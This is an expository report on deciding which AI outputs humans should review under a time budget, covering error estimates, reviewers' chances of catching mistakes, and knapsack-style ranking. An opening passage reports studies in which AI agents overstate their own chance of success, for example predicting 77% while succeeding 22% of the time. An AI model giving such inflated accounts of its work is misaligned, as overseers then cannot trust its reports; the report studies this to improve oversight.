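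Agents' estimates of their own success can be less accurate on long tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked AI agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. A prompt that framed the assessment as a search for bugs gave the best calibration. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that agents should estimate the chance that the whole task will succeed, rather than judge each step, because they can often reach the goal by several routes and no single step is then the correct one.

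Stated confidence can still help with ranking. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures for which it rated its chance of settling them as at least even. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that agents' scores are useful for ranking but need recalibration before they can be treated as probabilities. A firm has to recalibrate again when it changes models, and possibly when it trains the same model further, since *Position* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse.

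DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied how models use their confidence. They gave eight models from four families decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or whether a comment was toxic. Each model made a prediction and then chose to act on it or escalate it. In most runs the prompt also contained a rule of thumb and its accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. This let them estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half of its decisions.

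The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for two models. According to the fitted line, those two would escalate most decisions even at perfect accuracy. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%.

The researchers then removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 model-condition pairs (66%). Averages can hide errors in individual conditions. For example, GPT-5-mini's inferred accuracy was 80% on average, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions the inferred figure ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. Confidence inferred from behaviour may also differ from the figure the same models would give if asked.

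Finally, the researchers told two of the models that a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, so the best threshold was again 75%. The table shows the share of decisions to act or escalate that matched this threshold.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

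According to the paper's introduction, stating the costs has no effect by itself. That is roughly true of Qwen, but GPT-5-mini gained 11 points. Its reasoning can't be switched off completely, which may explain the difference.

Training Qwen to write out the cost calculation raised its score to 100% or nearly so, even on a type of decision it wasn't trained on. But when the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the trained model generated its own, usually between 75% and 85%. Its score then fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% at the four-to-one cost ratio. The model had learned to use p correctly but not to estimate it. A firm is therefore better off getting p from another source and doing the multiplication in ordinary software.

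### Agreement between repeated answers

Another approach is to run the same task several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign of error. This multiplies the computation required, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites an audit by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. It also cites Tan and colleagues, who drew fifteen answers per question and measured how much their meanings differed. This measure detected errors well when the answers varied (AUROC 0.88), but was worse than guessing when all fifteen gave the same wrong answer (0.46).

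Newer models may not fix this, because the same paper finds that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent. Asking models from several companies doesn't fully solve the problem either, because *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that confident errors recur across providers.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement, stated confidence, and the probability the model gave to its own answer being true as predictors of correctness. On 50 science questions, agreement correlated most strongly with correctness, but its correlation was only 0.31, compared with 0.21 and 0.19 for the other two. Stated confidence did better on a different measure. The sample was too small to show which predictor was best, and none was reliable enough to use alone.

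### A predictor trained on past errors

Bachar and colleagues trained a separate predictor, a simple regression, on past decisions to predict whether each new one was correct. Its inputs included the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers, the model's stated confidence, and flags the model could raise when evidence was missing or the moderation policy was unclear. The team then tried a range of thresholds on held-back data and kept the one with the lowest cost. That threshold was usually close to 50%.

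On 1,680 English texts, moderation with GPT-4o-mini had a reported cost of $132 with the best single signal and $38 with the predictor. The number of escalations fell from 331 to 148. On 1,500 short videos in twelve languages, the predictor did no better than the best single signal for three of nine models.

However, the reported savings are too large because the paper's formula removes the charge for an error once a moderator catches it, then subtracts the cost of that error again. The published figures imply that the predictor caught about 100 of the 150 errors in the text test. If each catch counts once, the total cost is roughly $120, compared with roughly $220 for the best single signal and $127 for publishing every decision unreviewed. The predictor is still much better than the single signal, but it barely beats having no review because a review cost 64% as much as an error and only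 about two-thirds of the escalated decisions were wrong.

The team also removed many correct decisions from the data to give the predictor enough errors to learn from. A platform that does the same should recalibrate the predictor on its normal traffic before using its output as p.

Similar predictors exist for agents. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a simple model on features of an agent's whole run. They report better calibration and ranking than earlier methods on eight benchmarks.

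### Error rates by class of output

A firm can also sort outputs into classes and use each class's past error rate as p. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, using the records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Researchers who use such records need to know which numbered line of treatment each patient was on. GPT-5-mini read each history and decided, at every change of drugs, whether a new line of treatment had begun.

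It made 56 errors in 780 decisions (7%), but the rate varied widely by type of case. It was wrong in 3 of the 488 cases (0.6%) where the patient moved to a different class of drug. When a particular two-drug combination was repeated, it was wrong in 8 of 17 cases (47%), because it is often unclear from the records whether the patient was resuming treatment after a break or had relapsed.

Narrow classes contain few reviewed cases, so the method blends the observed rate with a starting estimate:

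p = (e + 4π) / (n + 4),

where n is the number of reviewed decisions in the class, e is the number that clinicians overturned, and π is the starting estimate. The starting estimate counts as much as four reviews. If π is 20% and clinicians have overturned two decisions out of six, p is 2.8/10, or 28%. The method sets π from how clinicians have usually decided similar changes, so a decision that goes against their usual practice starts with a high p.

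Oni and colleagues simulated reviews in which clinicians first checked the patients whose decisions were most likely to contain an error. They measured how much review it took to reduce the share of patients with an undetected error to 5%.

| Order of review | Patients reviewed before 5% was reached |
|---|---|
| Random | 81.9% |
| Model's stated confidence, lowest first | 62.2% |
| Error rates from past reviews, highest first | 44.6% |
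| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

The model's stated confidence did poorly because it hardly varied, with 96% of its scores at 8 or more out of 10. Its expected calibration error was 0.278, compared with 0.058 for the method based on past reviews.

In practice clinicians would have to review more than 44.6% of patients, because they would not know when the remaining error had reached 5%. The method's estimate of that error typically fell to 5% only after they had reviewed 56% of patients, when the true figure was already 2.1%. The study is a simulation on one small set of records, and its 100 trial groups of 100 patients overlap heavily. It assumes that reviewers are always right and that every patient has the same stakes, so it tests only the estimate of p, not the full value-of-review rule. Error rates estimated only from outputs picked for review can also be biased, which is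 one reason to reserve some reviews for a random sample.

### What fifty clean reviews can prove

Even a good estimate of a class's error rate can leave the ranking uncertain. Suppose the outputs in one class have stakes of €10,000 and a 0.5 probability that review corrects an error. Reviewing one is worth €50 if the probability of error is 1% and €250 if it is 5%. If the same time spent on other outputs is worth €100, the class should rank below them at 1% and above them at 5%.

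Suppose that reviewers check fifty of these outputs and find no errors. The probability of this is 0.61 if p is 1% (0.99 multiplied by itself fifty times) and 0.08 if p is 5%, so the clean record favours the lower figure by about eight to one. A manager who thought the two figures equally likely beforehand should still see about an 11% chance that p is 5%. That makes the average p about 1.5% and a review worth about €73.

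These probabilities assume that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 60%, the chance of a clean record at p = 5% rises from 0.08 to 0.22, and the odds in favour of the lower figure drop to about three to one.

The blending formula can make the estimate of p look more precise than it is. With a starting estimate of 5%, fifty clean reviews bring p down to 0.4%, below both figures the manager was considering. This lowers the value of a review to about €19. Showing with 95% confidence that p is below 1% would take about 300 clean reviews, even with perfect reviewers.

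Calculating the ranking at both ends of the plausible range for p, the probability of error in a class of outputs, is safer than relying on a single estimate. If the order stays the same, a better estimate would not change the ranking. If the order changes, extra reviews of that class are worth more than the formula suggests, because they also improve the estimate of p for every later output in the class.

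## Estimating the chance that review changes the outcome

The stakes and the error probability are properties of the output. The correction probability, q, also depends on who reviews the output, what that person knows and what the firm lets them do about a mistake.

### The steps between an error and its correction

A review averts a loss only if the reviewer notices the error, is authorized and willing to act on it, can repair or stop the output, and does so before the harm occurs. If any step fails, the firm bears the full loss. So q, the probability that review averts the loss from an error, is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each measured among the cases where the earlier steps succeeded.

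Suppose the billing clerk notices 60% of wrong quantities. In 90% of those cases, the clerk is willing and permitted to hold the invoice. In 70% of the cases where the clerk acts, the correction or stop goes through before the software sends the invoice at six. This last figure covers the final two steps. Then q is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.38. With a 2% chance of error and €600 at stake, the review is worth about €4.50, compared with €12 for a perfect check. A manager who tested only whether clerks notice errors would value the review at €7.20.

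The breakdown also helps a firm decide what to improve. Raising the noticing figure by ten percentage points would increase q by about 0.06, slightly more than the same increase in either of the other figures. But training clerks to spot wrong quantities may take months, while moving the six o'clock deadline to seven may cost the firm almost nothing.

Each figure must cover only the cases left after the previous step. If clerks tend to find the hardest errors late in the afternoon, they have less time to correct the errors they notice than they have for the average invoice. Multiplying the catch rate by the share of all invoices that they could correct in time would then make q too high.

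### Measuring each step

| Step | Source of evidence | What to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the error | Seeded errors or second reviews | Share of known errors that the reviewer reports |
| Acts on it | Override logs | Share of correctly reported errors that lead to a hold or a change |
| Repairs or stops the output | Second reviews of changed outputs | Share of attempted corrections that work |
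| Does so in time | Timestamps and time to harm | Share of working corrections finished before the harm |

*Seeded errors* are mistakes that the firm plants in the review queue and removes before release. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial AI review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A firm that seeds only wrong figures could therefore overestimate q for outputs with missing information. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

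Seeded errors can also show how fast the catch rate rises with checking time. When Lijo planted wrong figures in drafts, an AI reviewer caught 32% of them with one lookup and all of them with nine.

*Second reviews* can be used to estimate a reviewer's catch rate without planting errors. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors in a batch and another, working independently, finds 10, with six on both lists. The first reviewer caught six of the second's ten, which suggests a catch rate of 60%, about 20 errors in total and four that both missed. If some errors are hard for everyone to find, as Litvak's seven omissions were, the lists overlap more than they would by chance and the estimated catch rate is too high.

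An *override log* records each time a reviewer objects to an output and what happened next. Someone has to judge which objections were right, because a supervisor who dismisses a mistaken objection has not prevented a correction.

Time to harm matters most for AI agents, which act while people are still reading their output. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests measuring the delay before someone detects an error and the effects that remain after recovery. If an agent has emailed the wrong price to a hundred customers, stopping it protects only the customers it has not yet reached. The paper cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Short runs leave less to undo but use more reviewer time.

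### What the reviewer knows

A skilled reviewer can still have nothing to add if they have only the information the AI system had. Suppose a delivery note records 40 bags when the lorry carried 100. A careful clerk who compares the invoice with the note will approve the invoice, just as the AI system did. The worker who loaded the lorry would spot the mistake, even with no training in accounts. Access to different information is therefore a reason to choose a reviewer, separate from skill.

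Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-Making*, offer a way to measure the difference. The paper also circulates as *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (2025). For two parties, A and B, they define

complementary value of B's information = best expected result using what A and B know − best expected result using what A knows.

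For example, releasing one of the online shop's drafts with an error probability of 5% is worth €0.50 on average. Suppose that for one draft in ten, the customer has also telephoned the shop, and the AI system has no record of the calls. Those drafts are wrong 41% of the time, and the others 1% of the time. A staff member who knows about the calls would withhold the first group and release the second. This would raise the average value to €0.81 per draft, so the staff member's knowledge is worth €0.31 per draft. A colleague who knows only what the AI system has taken into account would add nothing.

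Guo and colleagues estimate such values from real cases by training one statistical model to predict the true state from A's decisions alone, and another to predict it from A's decisions plus B's information. They then calculate the best action under each model and compare the results. This method assumes that A's decisions reflect all the information A used. The estimate is an upper limit because people may not make the best use of what they know.

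They tested the idea in a preregistered experiment in which 421 people estimated the prices of 12 houses each, first alone and then with an AI prediction. Everyone saw six features of each house, but the researchers had disguised two so that people could not interpret them. One AI model used all six features, with noise added to reduce its accuracy, and the other used only the four that people understood. Both models were off by about 14% on average, but by the framework's estimate, the first offered complementary information worth 4.6 percentage points of error, compared with 2.0 for the second.

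People reduced their error by 6.2 points with the first model and 6.0 with the second, a small difference with overlapping uncertainty intervals. Since the second model contained only 2.0 points of new information, much of the 6.0-point gain probably came from people making better use of information they already had. The gap widened when the display also highlighted the features through which the AI prediction added information, with reductions of 6.9 and 5.3 points. With the first model, a standard explanation of the prediction did no better than no explanation (5.9 and 6.0 points). The researchers built the difference in information into the task, so the experiment shows that the measure can work but doesn't show how often such differences arise in practice.

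For choosing reviewers, it is more useful to measure what a person adds to the AI system's predictions than what the AI system adds to the person's judgement. Guo and colleagues found that radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays added information to the predictions of all five AI models they tested, judged against blood tests, so a radiologist who reviews these predictions has something to contribute. In a test of detecting faked videos, the AI predictions held about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's own judgements held about 15%. When people saw the AI predictions before deciding, their decisions held only about 30%, less than half as much as the AI predictions alone.

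### How well people check AI work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tracked how people checked an AI coding agent's work. The study gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and an agent that, without their knowledge, produced a correct solution, a solution with a visible failure or one with a silent defect that passed the supplied tests. Participants were told that passing the tests did not guarantee a correct solution. The table tracks the 71 tasks that had a silent defect and a usable result.

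| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Any checking beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| A check of a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognition of the defect | 30 |
| A working repair | 26 |

Participants repaired 26 of the 30 defects they recognised and fixed two more by other routes, which makes 28 repairs in 71 tasks, or 39%. In most of the tasks without a repair, participants never had evidence of a defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not. Participants were free to edit the code, so the study did not test the effect of limited authority. A reviewer who needs someone's permission to block a release could do worse.

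Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they left the defect in place, so a firm cannot estimate q by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time was a better guide. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they recognised the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. The repair rate rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. Practice may explain some of the increase, but the increase suggests that telling reviewers what they missed is worth trying.

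People also seem to catch fewer errors when errors are rare. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Two-thirds of the agent's solutions in the experiment were wrong, whereas a reviewer whose AI system errs once in fifty outputs will often see dozens of correct ones in a row. A catch rate measured in a laboratory may therefore overstate the rate in routine work.

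*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that use a web browser. In the first study, 12 employees of a technology firm supervised an agent on three tasks, such as comparing the cost of annual passes and day tickets for an aquarium. Of the 31 attempts that did not run out of time or break down, 16 ended with a wrong result. A redesigned display helped another 12 people find errors faster but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. A faster check that catches the same share of errors is still worth more per minute, but people who missed an error with the new display were more confident that the agent was right.

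AI advice can also lead reviewers to abandon correct answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the AI system was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 65% of cases. They kept it in 92% of cases when they thought that none of the sources supported the AI answer, but in 35% (8 of 23) when at least one seemed to. Wrong outputs with convincing citations may therefore have a particularly low q.

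The published counts also give an overall correction rate of 34%. The AI system was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians' final answers were right in 31 of those. In the 44 cases where both had started out wrong, no physician ended up with the right answer. The physicians also gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI system was right. The AI system's answers improved the physicians' work, but the value of review depends on whether the physicians improved the AI system's work. As final reviewers, they would have lowered accuracy from the AI system's own 87.5%.

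Other medical trials suggest the same weakness. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more reassuring trial, in which pathologists lost accuracy after AI assistance in 0.6% of observations. But that figure includes observations where the AI system was right, so it doesn't measure how often pathologists catch the system's mistakes, which is what q requires.

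### What an approval rate can show

Agents often ask for permission before they run a command or make a purchase. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment, and some described approving commands without examining them. An approval rate near 100% can result from this habit or from careful review of work that is nearly always right.

If 2% of outputs are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98%. The online shop's reviewer, who catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct drafts, approves about 94%, so a manager who took a lower approval rate as a sign of diligence would think this reviewer more diligent than the perfect one.

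Combined with an estimate of p, the approval rate limits the share of errors that reviewers could be catching, because they cannot catch more errors than the number of outputs they stop or change. If 2% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer intervenes in 0.5%, the reviewer catches at most a quarter of the errors, and fewer if some interventions are false alarms. Seeding a few known errors among the outputs would show how close the actual share is to a quarter.

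A high approval rate can also mean that errors are rare. That is a good reason to review less, but p already accounts for it, so lowering q as well would count the same fact twice.

### Extra reviews for borderline papers

Large AI conferences usually aim for at least three or four reviews per paper and have some reviewer time left over. A further review seldom changes the decision on a paper that reviewers all like or all dislike. Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026), in *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, propose giving the spare reviews to papers near the acceptance cutoff. Before any person reads the submissions, a language model compares them in pairs, and a statistical model turns the results into a ranking. People make every acceptance decision without seeing the ranking.

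The researchers tried this on 1,000 papers submitted to one conference in 2025, using 20,000 comparisons by GPT-5-mini. They defined the borderline band as the 30% of papers around the cutoff. Of the papers GPT-5-mini placed in the band, 41% belonged there according to the human scores and decisions, compared with 30% for a random choice.

To estimate the effect of one more review, the researchers used papers that already had at least four reviews. They fitted a model that predicts acceptance from the average and spread of a paper's scores, then removed one review at a time and counted how often the prediction flipped. Flips were 2.4 percentage points more common inside the band than outside it (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.5).

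For a conference with 30,000 submissions and 9,000 spare reviews, random allocation would put 2,700 reviews on borderline papers. The ranking would put 3,690 there, or 990 more. Multiplying those 990 extra reviews by 0.024 gives about 24 improved decisions, with a range of 3 to 45 if only the flip rate is uncertain. Epstein and colleagues estimate the computing cost at about $75 per improved decision.

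However, their test counts changed decisions, and an extra review can turn a right decision into a wrong one. They acknowledge that only a randomised trial could establish the effect. The stakes may also be lower near the cutoff, because choosing the worse of two nearly equal papers does a conference little harm. The proposal selects papers by the chance that another review would change the decision, which is close to q. A conference that also cared about L would need to consider which changes matter.

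### The cost of finding out who improves the work

*Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) shows why a firm can go wrong by picking the reviewer who does best on a test of the same work. The reviewers in the study were AI models, not people. A model called Haiku-5-5 answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and two other models read its answers and gave their own final answers.

| Procedure | Correct when answering alone | Errors repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Correct after review |
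|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original answers | – | – | – | 786 |
| Haiku-4-5 reviews | 803 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini reviews | 803 | 93 | 66 | 813 |

The two reviewers scored the same when working alone. When they reviewed answers, one increased the number correct and the other reduced it, even though the second fixed slightly more errors. The number correct after review is the original number correct, plus the errors fixed, minus the correct answers made wrong. A firm that records only the errors its reviewers catch would therefore choose the reviewer who made the work worse.

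Finding this out costs money because someone has to establish the true answers. Bui and Mai ask how few true answers a firm must buy to be certain which procedure is best for a given batch. The firm can skip items on which all procedures agree, since these cannot affect the comparison. It buys true answers for the other items until no other procedure could catch up with the leading one, even if every remaining answer favoured that other procedure.

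On batches of 700 questions, with a tolerance of seven correct answers, checking questions in random order required 599 true answers on average. Starting with the questions on which the rivals disagreed required 250, and concentrating on the rivals that could still win required 223. With hindsight, 145 would have been enough. Most of the saving therefore comes from skipping questions on which the rivals agree, which a firm can do without special software.

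On new questions, procedures chosen this way were right 79.7% of the time, compared with 76.8% when Bui and Mai chose by the reviewers' separate test scores. For two of the four models that wrote the original answers, the chosen procedure was to keep those answers without review. On a second task, checking figures in short tables, the two ways of choosing did equally well.

If reviews cost money too, buying the review before the true answer can save money. Suppose a review costs €1, a true answer costs €4, and the reviewer agrees with the original three times in four. The firm can settle a case by buying the review and paying for the true answer only if the reviewer disagrees, for an expected cost of €2 instead of €4. Savings are harder to find over a whole batch. Bui and Mai construct cases in which one purchase would settle the choice, but a firm that doesn't know which one must make about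 one purchase for every two unresolved outputs.

Comparing reviewers is also easier than measuring q. In a third test, on 48 reports about electricity demand in Singapore, two procedures gave different figures for only five. Recalculation showed that both figures were wrong in all five, so the procedures were equally accurate. It also showed that 35 of the 43 shared figures were wrong. A firm can learn whose version to release by checking only disagreements, but to estimate q it must also check some of the outputs that the reviewer left unchanged.

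A clerk may also be slower or less attentive next month. Bui and Mai's guarantee covers only the batch the firm audited, so the firm would need to repeat the comparison from time to time.

### Rough classes instead of one hidden value

Ranking outputs by p × L gives the same order as assuming that q is equal for all of them, so a firm that leaves q out is still estimating it. This is true even though q may be hard to estimate well, since it varies with the reviewer, the time of day and the kind of error.

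The evidence is against assuming that reviewers are equally likely to correct every defect. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, although the people and tools were the same. If two outputs with those correction probabilities each carry an expected loss of €10, reviewing the first is worth €0.80 and reviewing the second €7.50, but expected-loss selection ranks them equally.

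The firm could sort outputs into three rough classes, with q, the chance that review changes the outcome, set at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. It would then value the two reviews at €2 and €8. These figures would be wrong but would still rank the reviews correctly. If a cautious manager put both outputs in the middle class, the firm would be no worse off than if it had ignored q.

Rough classes do harm when the differences between them aren't real. Suppose two outputs both have a true q of 0.5, but the manager puts one in the low class and the other in the high class. The firm would then review the one in the high class first, even if its expected loss were only 30% of the other's. It is safest for the firm to start with a single class and split it only when it has evidence of a large difference in q.

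Twenty seeded errors of each kind are enough to sort the kinds into classes by how often reviewers correct them. If reviewers correct 4 of 20 errors of one kind and 15 of 20 of another, the 95% confidence intervals are about 6% to 44% and 51% to 91%, so the two kinds belong in different classes. If they correct 8 and 11, the difference is too small to justify separate classes.

A decision may also stay the same across the whole plausible range of q. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* used a simulation to compare reviewing only AI-flagged cases with combining AI flags and ordinary review. When reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that the AI system flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with AI flags alone and 24 with the combination. When reviewers corrected all of them, 21 and 27 jurisdictions did. More jurisdictions reached the target with the combination in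 both cases, so an official choosing on that basis would not need a more precise estimate of q. A firm can test its own review queue the same way and use seeded errors only for the outputs whose place in the queue changes with q.

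## Choosing which outputs to review under a fixed budget

Suppose the building-supplies firm now uses its AI system for contracts, quotes and product descriptions as well as invoices, and one clerk has 400 minutes a day to check the drafts. The manager can plan the day in five steps:

1. Remove the outputs that law or company policy says a person must review, and reserve time for them. Today they need 100 minutes.
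2. Set aside part of the remaining time, here 10% or 30 minutes, for outputs picked by chance, which can reveal errors that the scores miss.
3. Score the other outputs by multiplying p, q and L, and estimate how many minutes each review would take.
4. Rank them by value per minute.
5. Review from the top of the list until the time runs out, which is after 270 minutes.

| Output | Number | Minutes per review | Value of each review | Value per minute | Running total of minutes |
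|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier contracts | 6 | 20 | €300 | €15 | 120 |
| Large invoices | 20 | 3 | €15 | €5 | 180 |
| Quotes | 15 | 6 | €18 | €3 | 270 |
| Small invoices | 100 | 2 | €2 | €1 | 470 |
| Product descriptions | 200 | 3 | €0.60 | €0.20 | 1,070 |

The clerk has time to check the first three groups, which averts an expected loss of €2,370. Checking a quote is worth more than checking a large invoice, but it takes twice as long, so the large invoices come first.

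### Reviews that the law requires

Some laws require a person to decide every case of a certain kind, even when the review has little expected value per minute. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers to let software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision.

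Other laws give people a right to ask for a review. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally bars fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing them a loan. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. A lender relying on either of these two exceptions doesn't have to review every refusal, but it needs to keep some reviewer time free for an unpredictable number of requests.

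The lender can also avoid the ban by having a person make each decision. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, this person must have the authority and competence to change the result, and a token check does not count. Authority to act is also one of the steps that make up q.

Required reviews leave less time for other reviews. Suppose a new law adds 100 minutes of required reviews to the clerk's day. After the 10% random share, 180 minutes remain, so the clerk no longer reaches the quotes and the firm loses €270 of value. If the new reviews prevent less than €270 of expected loss, the firm's total expected loss rises. The law may still be justified, because it may protect people whose losses the firm leaves out of L. The firm also loses less than €270 if the clerk would have chosen some of the same outputs anyway. A company policy that requires the same reviews has the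 same effect on the budget, but the manager can change it.

### The price of a reviewer's minute

The *cutoff value* is the value per minute of the best output left unreviewed. Here it is €1 a minute because the small invoices are next on the list. One more hour of the clerk's time would prevent €60 of expected loss, so the firm should pay for it if the clerk costs €30 an hour. This holds for another 200 minutes, until the clerk has checked all the small invoices. The cutoff then falls to €0.20 a minute, less than the €0.50 a minute the clerk costs, so the firm should stop paying for more review.

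The cutoff shows how much extra review time is worth. Losing the same amount of time costs the firm at least as much, because the clerk has to skip reviews that rank above the cutoff. For example, a 30-minute meeting with the clerk displaces reviews of five quotes, which would avert €90 of losses. If the firm publishes the cutoff, a colleague who wants the meeting can see that it would cost the firm at least €30.

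Ranking requires a complete list, but outputs arrive throughout the day. If today's outputs are similar to yesterday's, the clerk can use yesterday's cutoff and review each output as it arrives if the review is worth more than €1 a minute, while the software releases the rest at once. On a day with ten contracts instead of six, the clerk would run out of time before reaching the last quotes. The manager should raise the cutoff when the clerk's time is running out faster than usual, and lower it on a slow day.

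*Data-driven Competitive Algorithms for Online Knapsack and Set Cover* (2020) describes a formal version, in which the cutoff depends on how much of the capacity is already in use. It assumes that each item is small compared with the capacity and that the highest and lowest possible values per unit are known. If the highest is γ times the lowest, the method achieves at least 1/(ln(γ) + 1) of the best total possible with hindsight, and no other method can guarantee a larger share. The firm's values range from €0.20 to €15, so γ is 75 and the method guarantees about 19% of the best total, even if the items arrive in the worst possible order. A firm whose days are similar can usually expect to do much better by forecasting the cutoff from past records.

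### When ranking by value per minute fails

Suppose the clerk has 60 minutes left and two outputs to choose from. Reviewing the first takes 6 minutes and is worth €66, or €11 a minute. Reviewing the second takes 60 minutes and is worth €600, or €10 a minute. The short review ranks first, but after it the clerk no longer has time for the long one. The firm gets €66 instead of €600, and the clerk has nothing to do for the remaining 54 minutes.

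This is a case of the *knapsack problem*, the problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a limited capacity. As Park and colleagues note, ranking by value per unit of cost is only a rule of thumb when items differ in cost and reviewers can't do part of one. There is no limit to how much value this ranking can lose. For example, if the short review took one minute and was worth €11, it would still crowd out the €600 review.

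The standard fix is to compare the ranked selection with the single most valuable output that fits, and choose whichever is worth more. Pferschy, Schauer and Thielen (2019), in *The Product Knapsack Problem*, note that the ranking method needs this comparison to have any guarantee. With it, the firm always gets at least half of the best possible total. The first output in the ranking that doesn't fit, together with those above it, would take more than the available time. Because these outputs have the highest value per minute, together they are worth at least as much as the best possible plan. So either the outputs above it or that output alone must be worth at least half as much as the best plan.

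The repaired method can yield close to half the value of the best plan. Suppose the budget is 60 minutes, one output takes 31 minutes to review and is worth €320, and two others take 30 minutes each and are worth €300 each. The first has the highest value per minute and the highest value of any single output, so the repaired method chooses it and gets €320. The best plan is to review the other two for €600.

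Software can find the best plan exactly. It considers the outputs one at a time and compares the highest total value possible with and without each one, for every whole number of minutes up to the budget. For the 341 outputs in the table and a budget of 270 minutes, this takes about 92,000 simple steps, and a computer finishes them almost instantly. Ranking is still useful because it gives the firm a cutoff for outputs that have not arrived yet.

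The problem is smaller when every review is short compared with the budget, because the time left over is always less than one review. If no review takes more than a share δ of the budget, ranking achieves at least 1 − δ of the best total. The clerk's longest review takes 20 of 270 minutes, so ranking achieves at least about 93% of it. *An Improved FPTAS for 0-1 Knapsack* (2019) uses a similar bound, in which ranking falls short by no more than the value of the most valuable item. Errors in the estimates of p, q and L will often cost the firm more than this shortfall.

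These guarantees assume that the values of reviewing different outputs add up. They may not if, for example, a mistake in a price list also appears in ten quotes, because checking the list makes checking the quotes less valuable. *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β* (Baliga, Xie and Byju, 2026) proves that the repaired method then guarantees about 42.9% of the best total, provided that the reviewer recalculates the values after each choice. The reviewer must also skip any output that doesn't fit in the remaining time and continue down the list, since stopping there lowers the guarantee to 35.8%. Dividing the value by any power of the time other than the first, such as its square root, removes the guarantee altogether.

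Short reviews help less when values overlap. By Baliga and colleagues' formula, the clerk's guarantee would then be about 60%, and never more than 63% however short the reviews were. The proof also requires that each review adds less as more reviews are done, so it doesn't cover information that is worth more in combination, such as the two numbers in Howard's bidding example.

### How long each review should take

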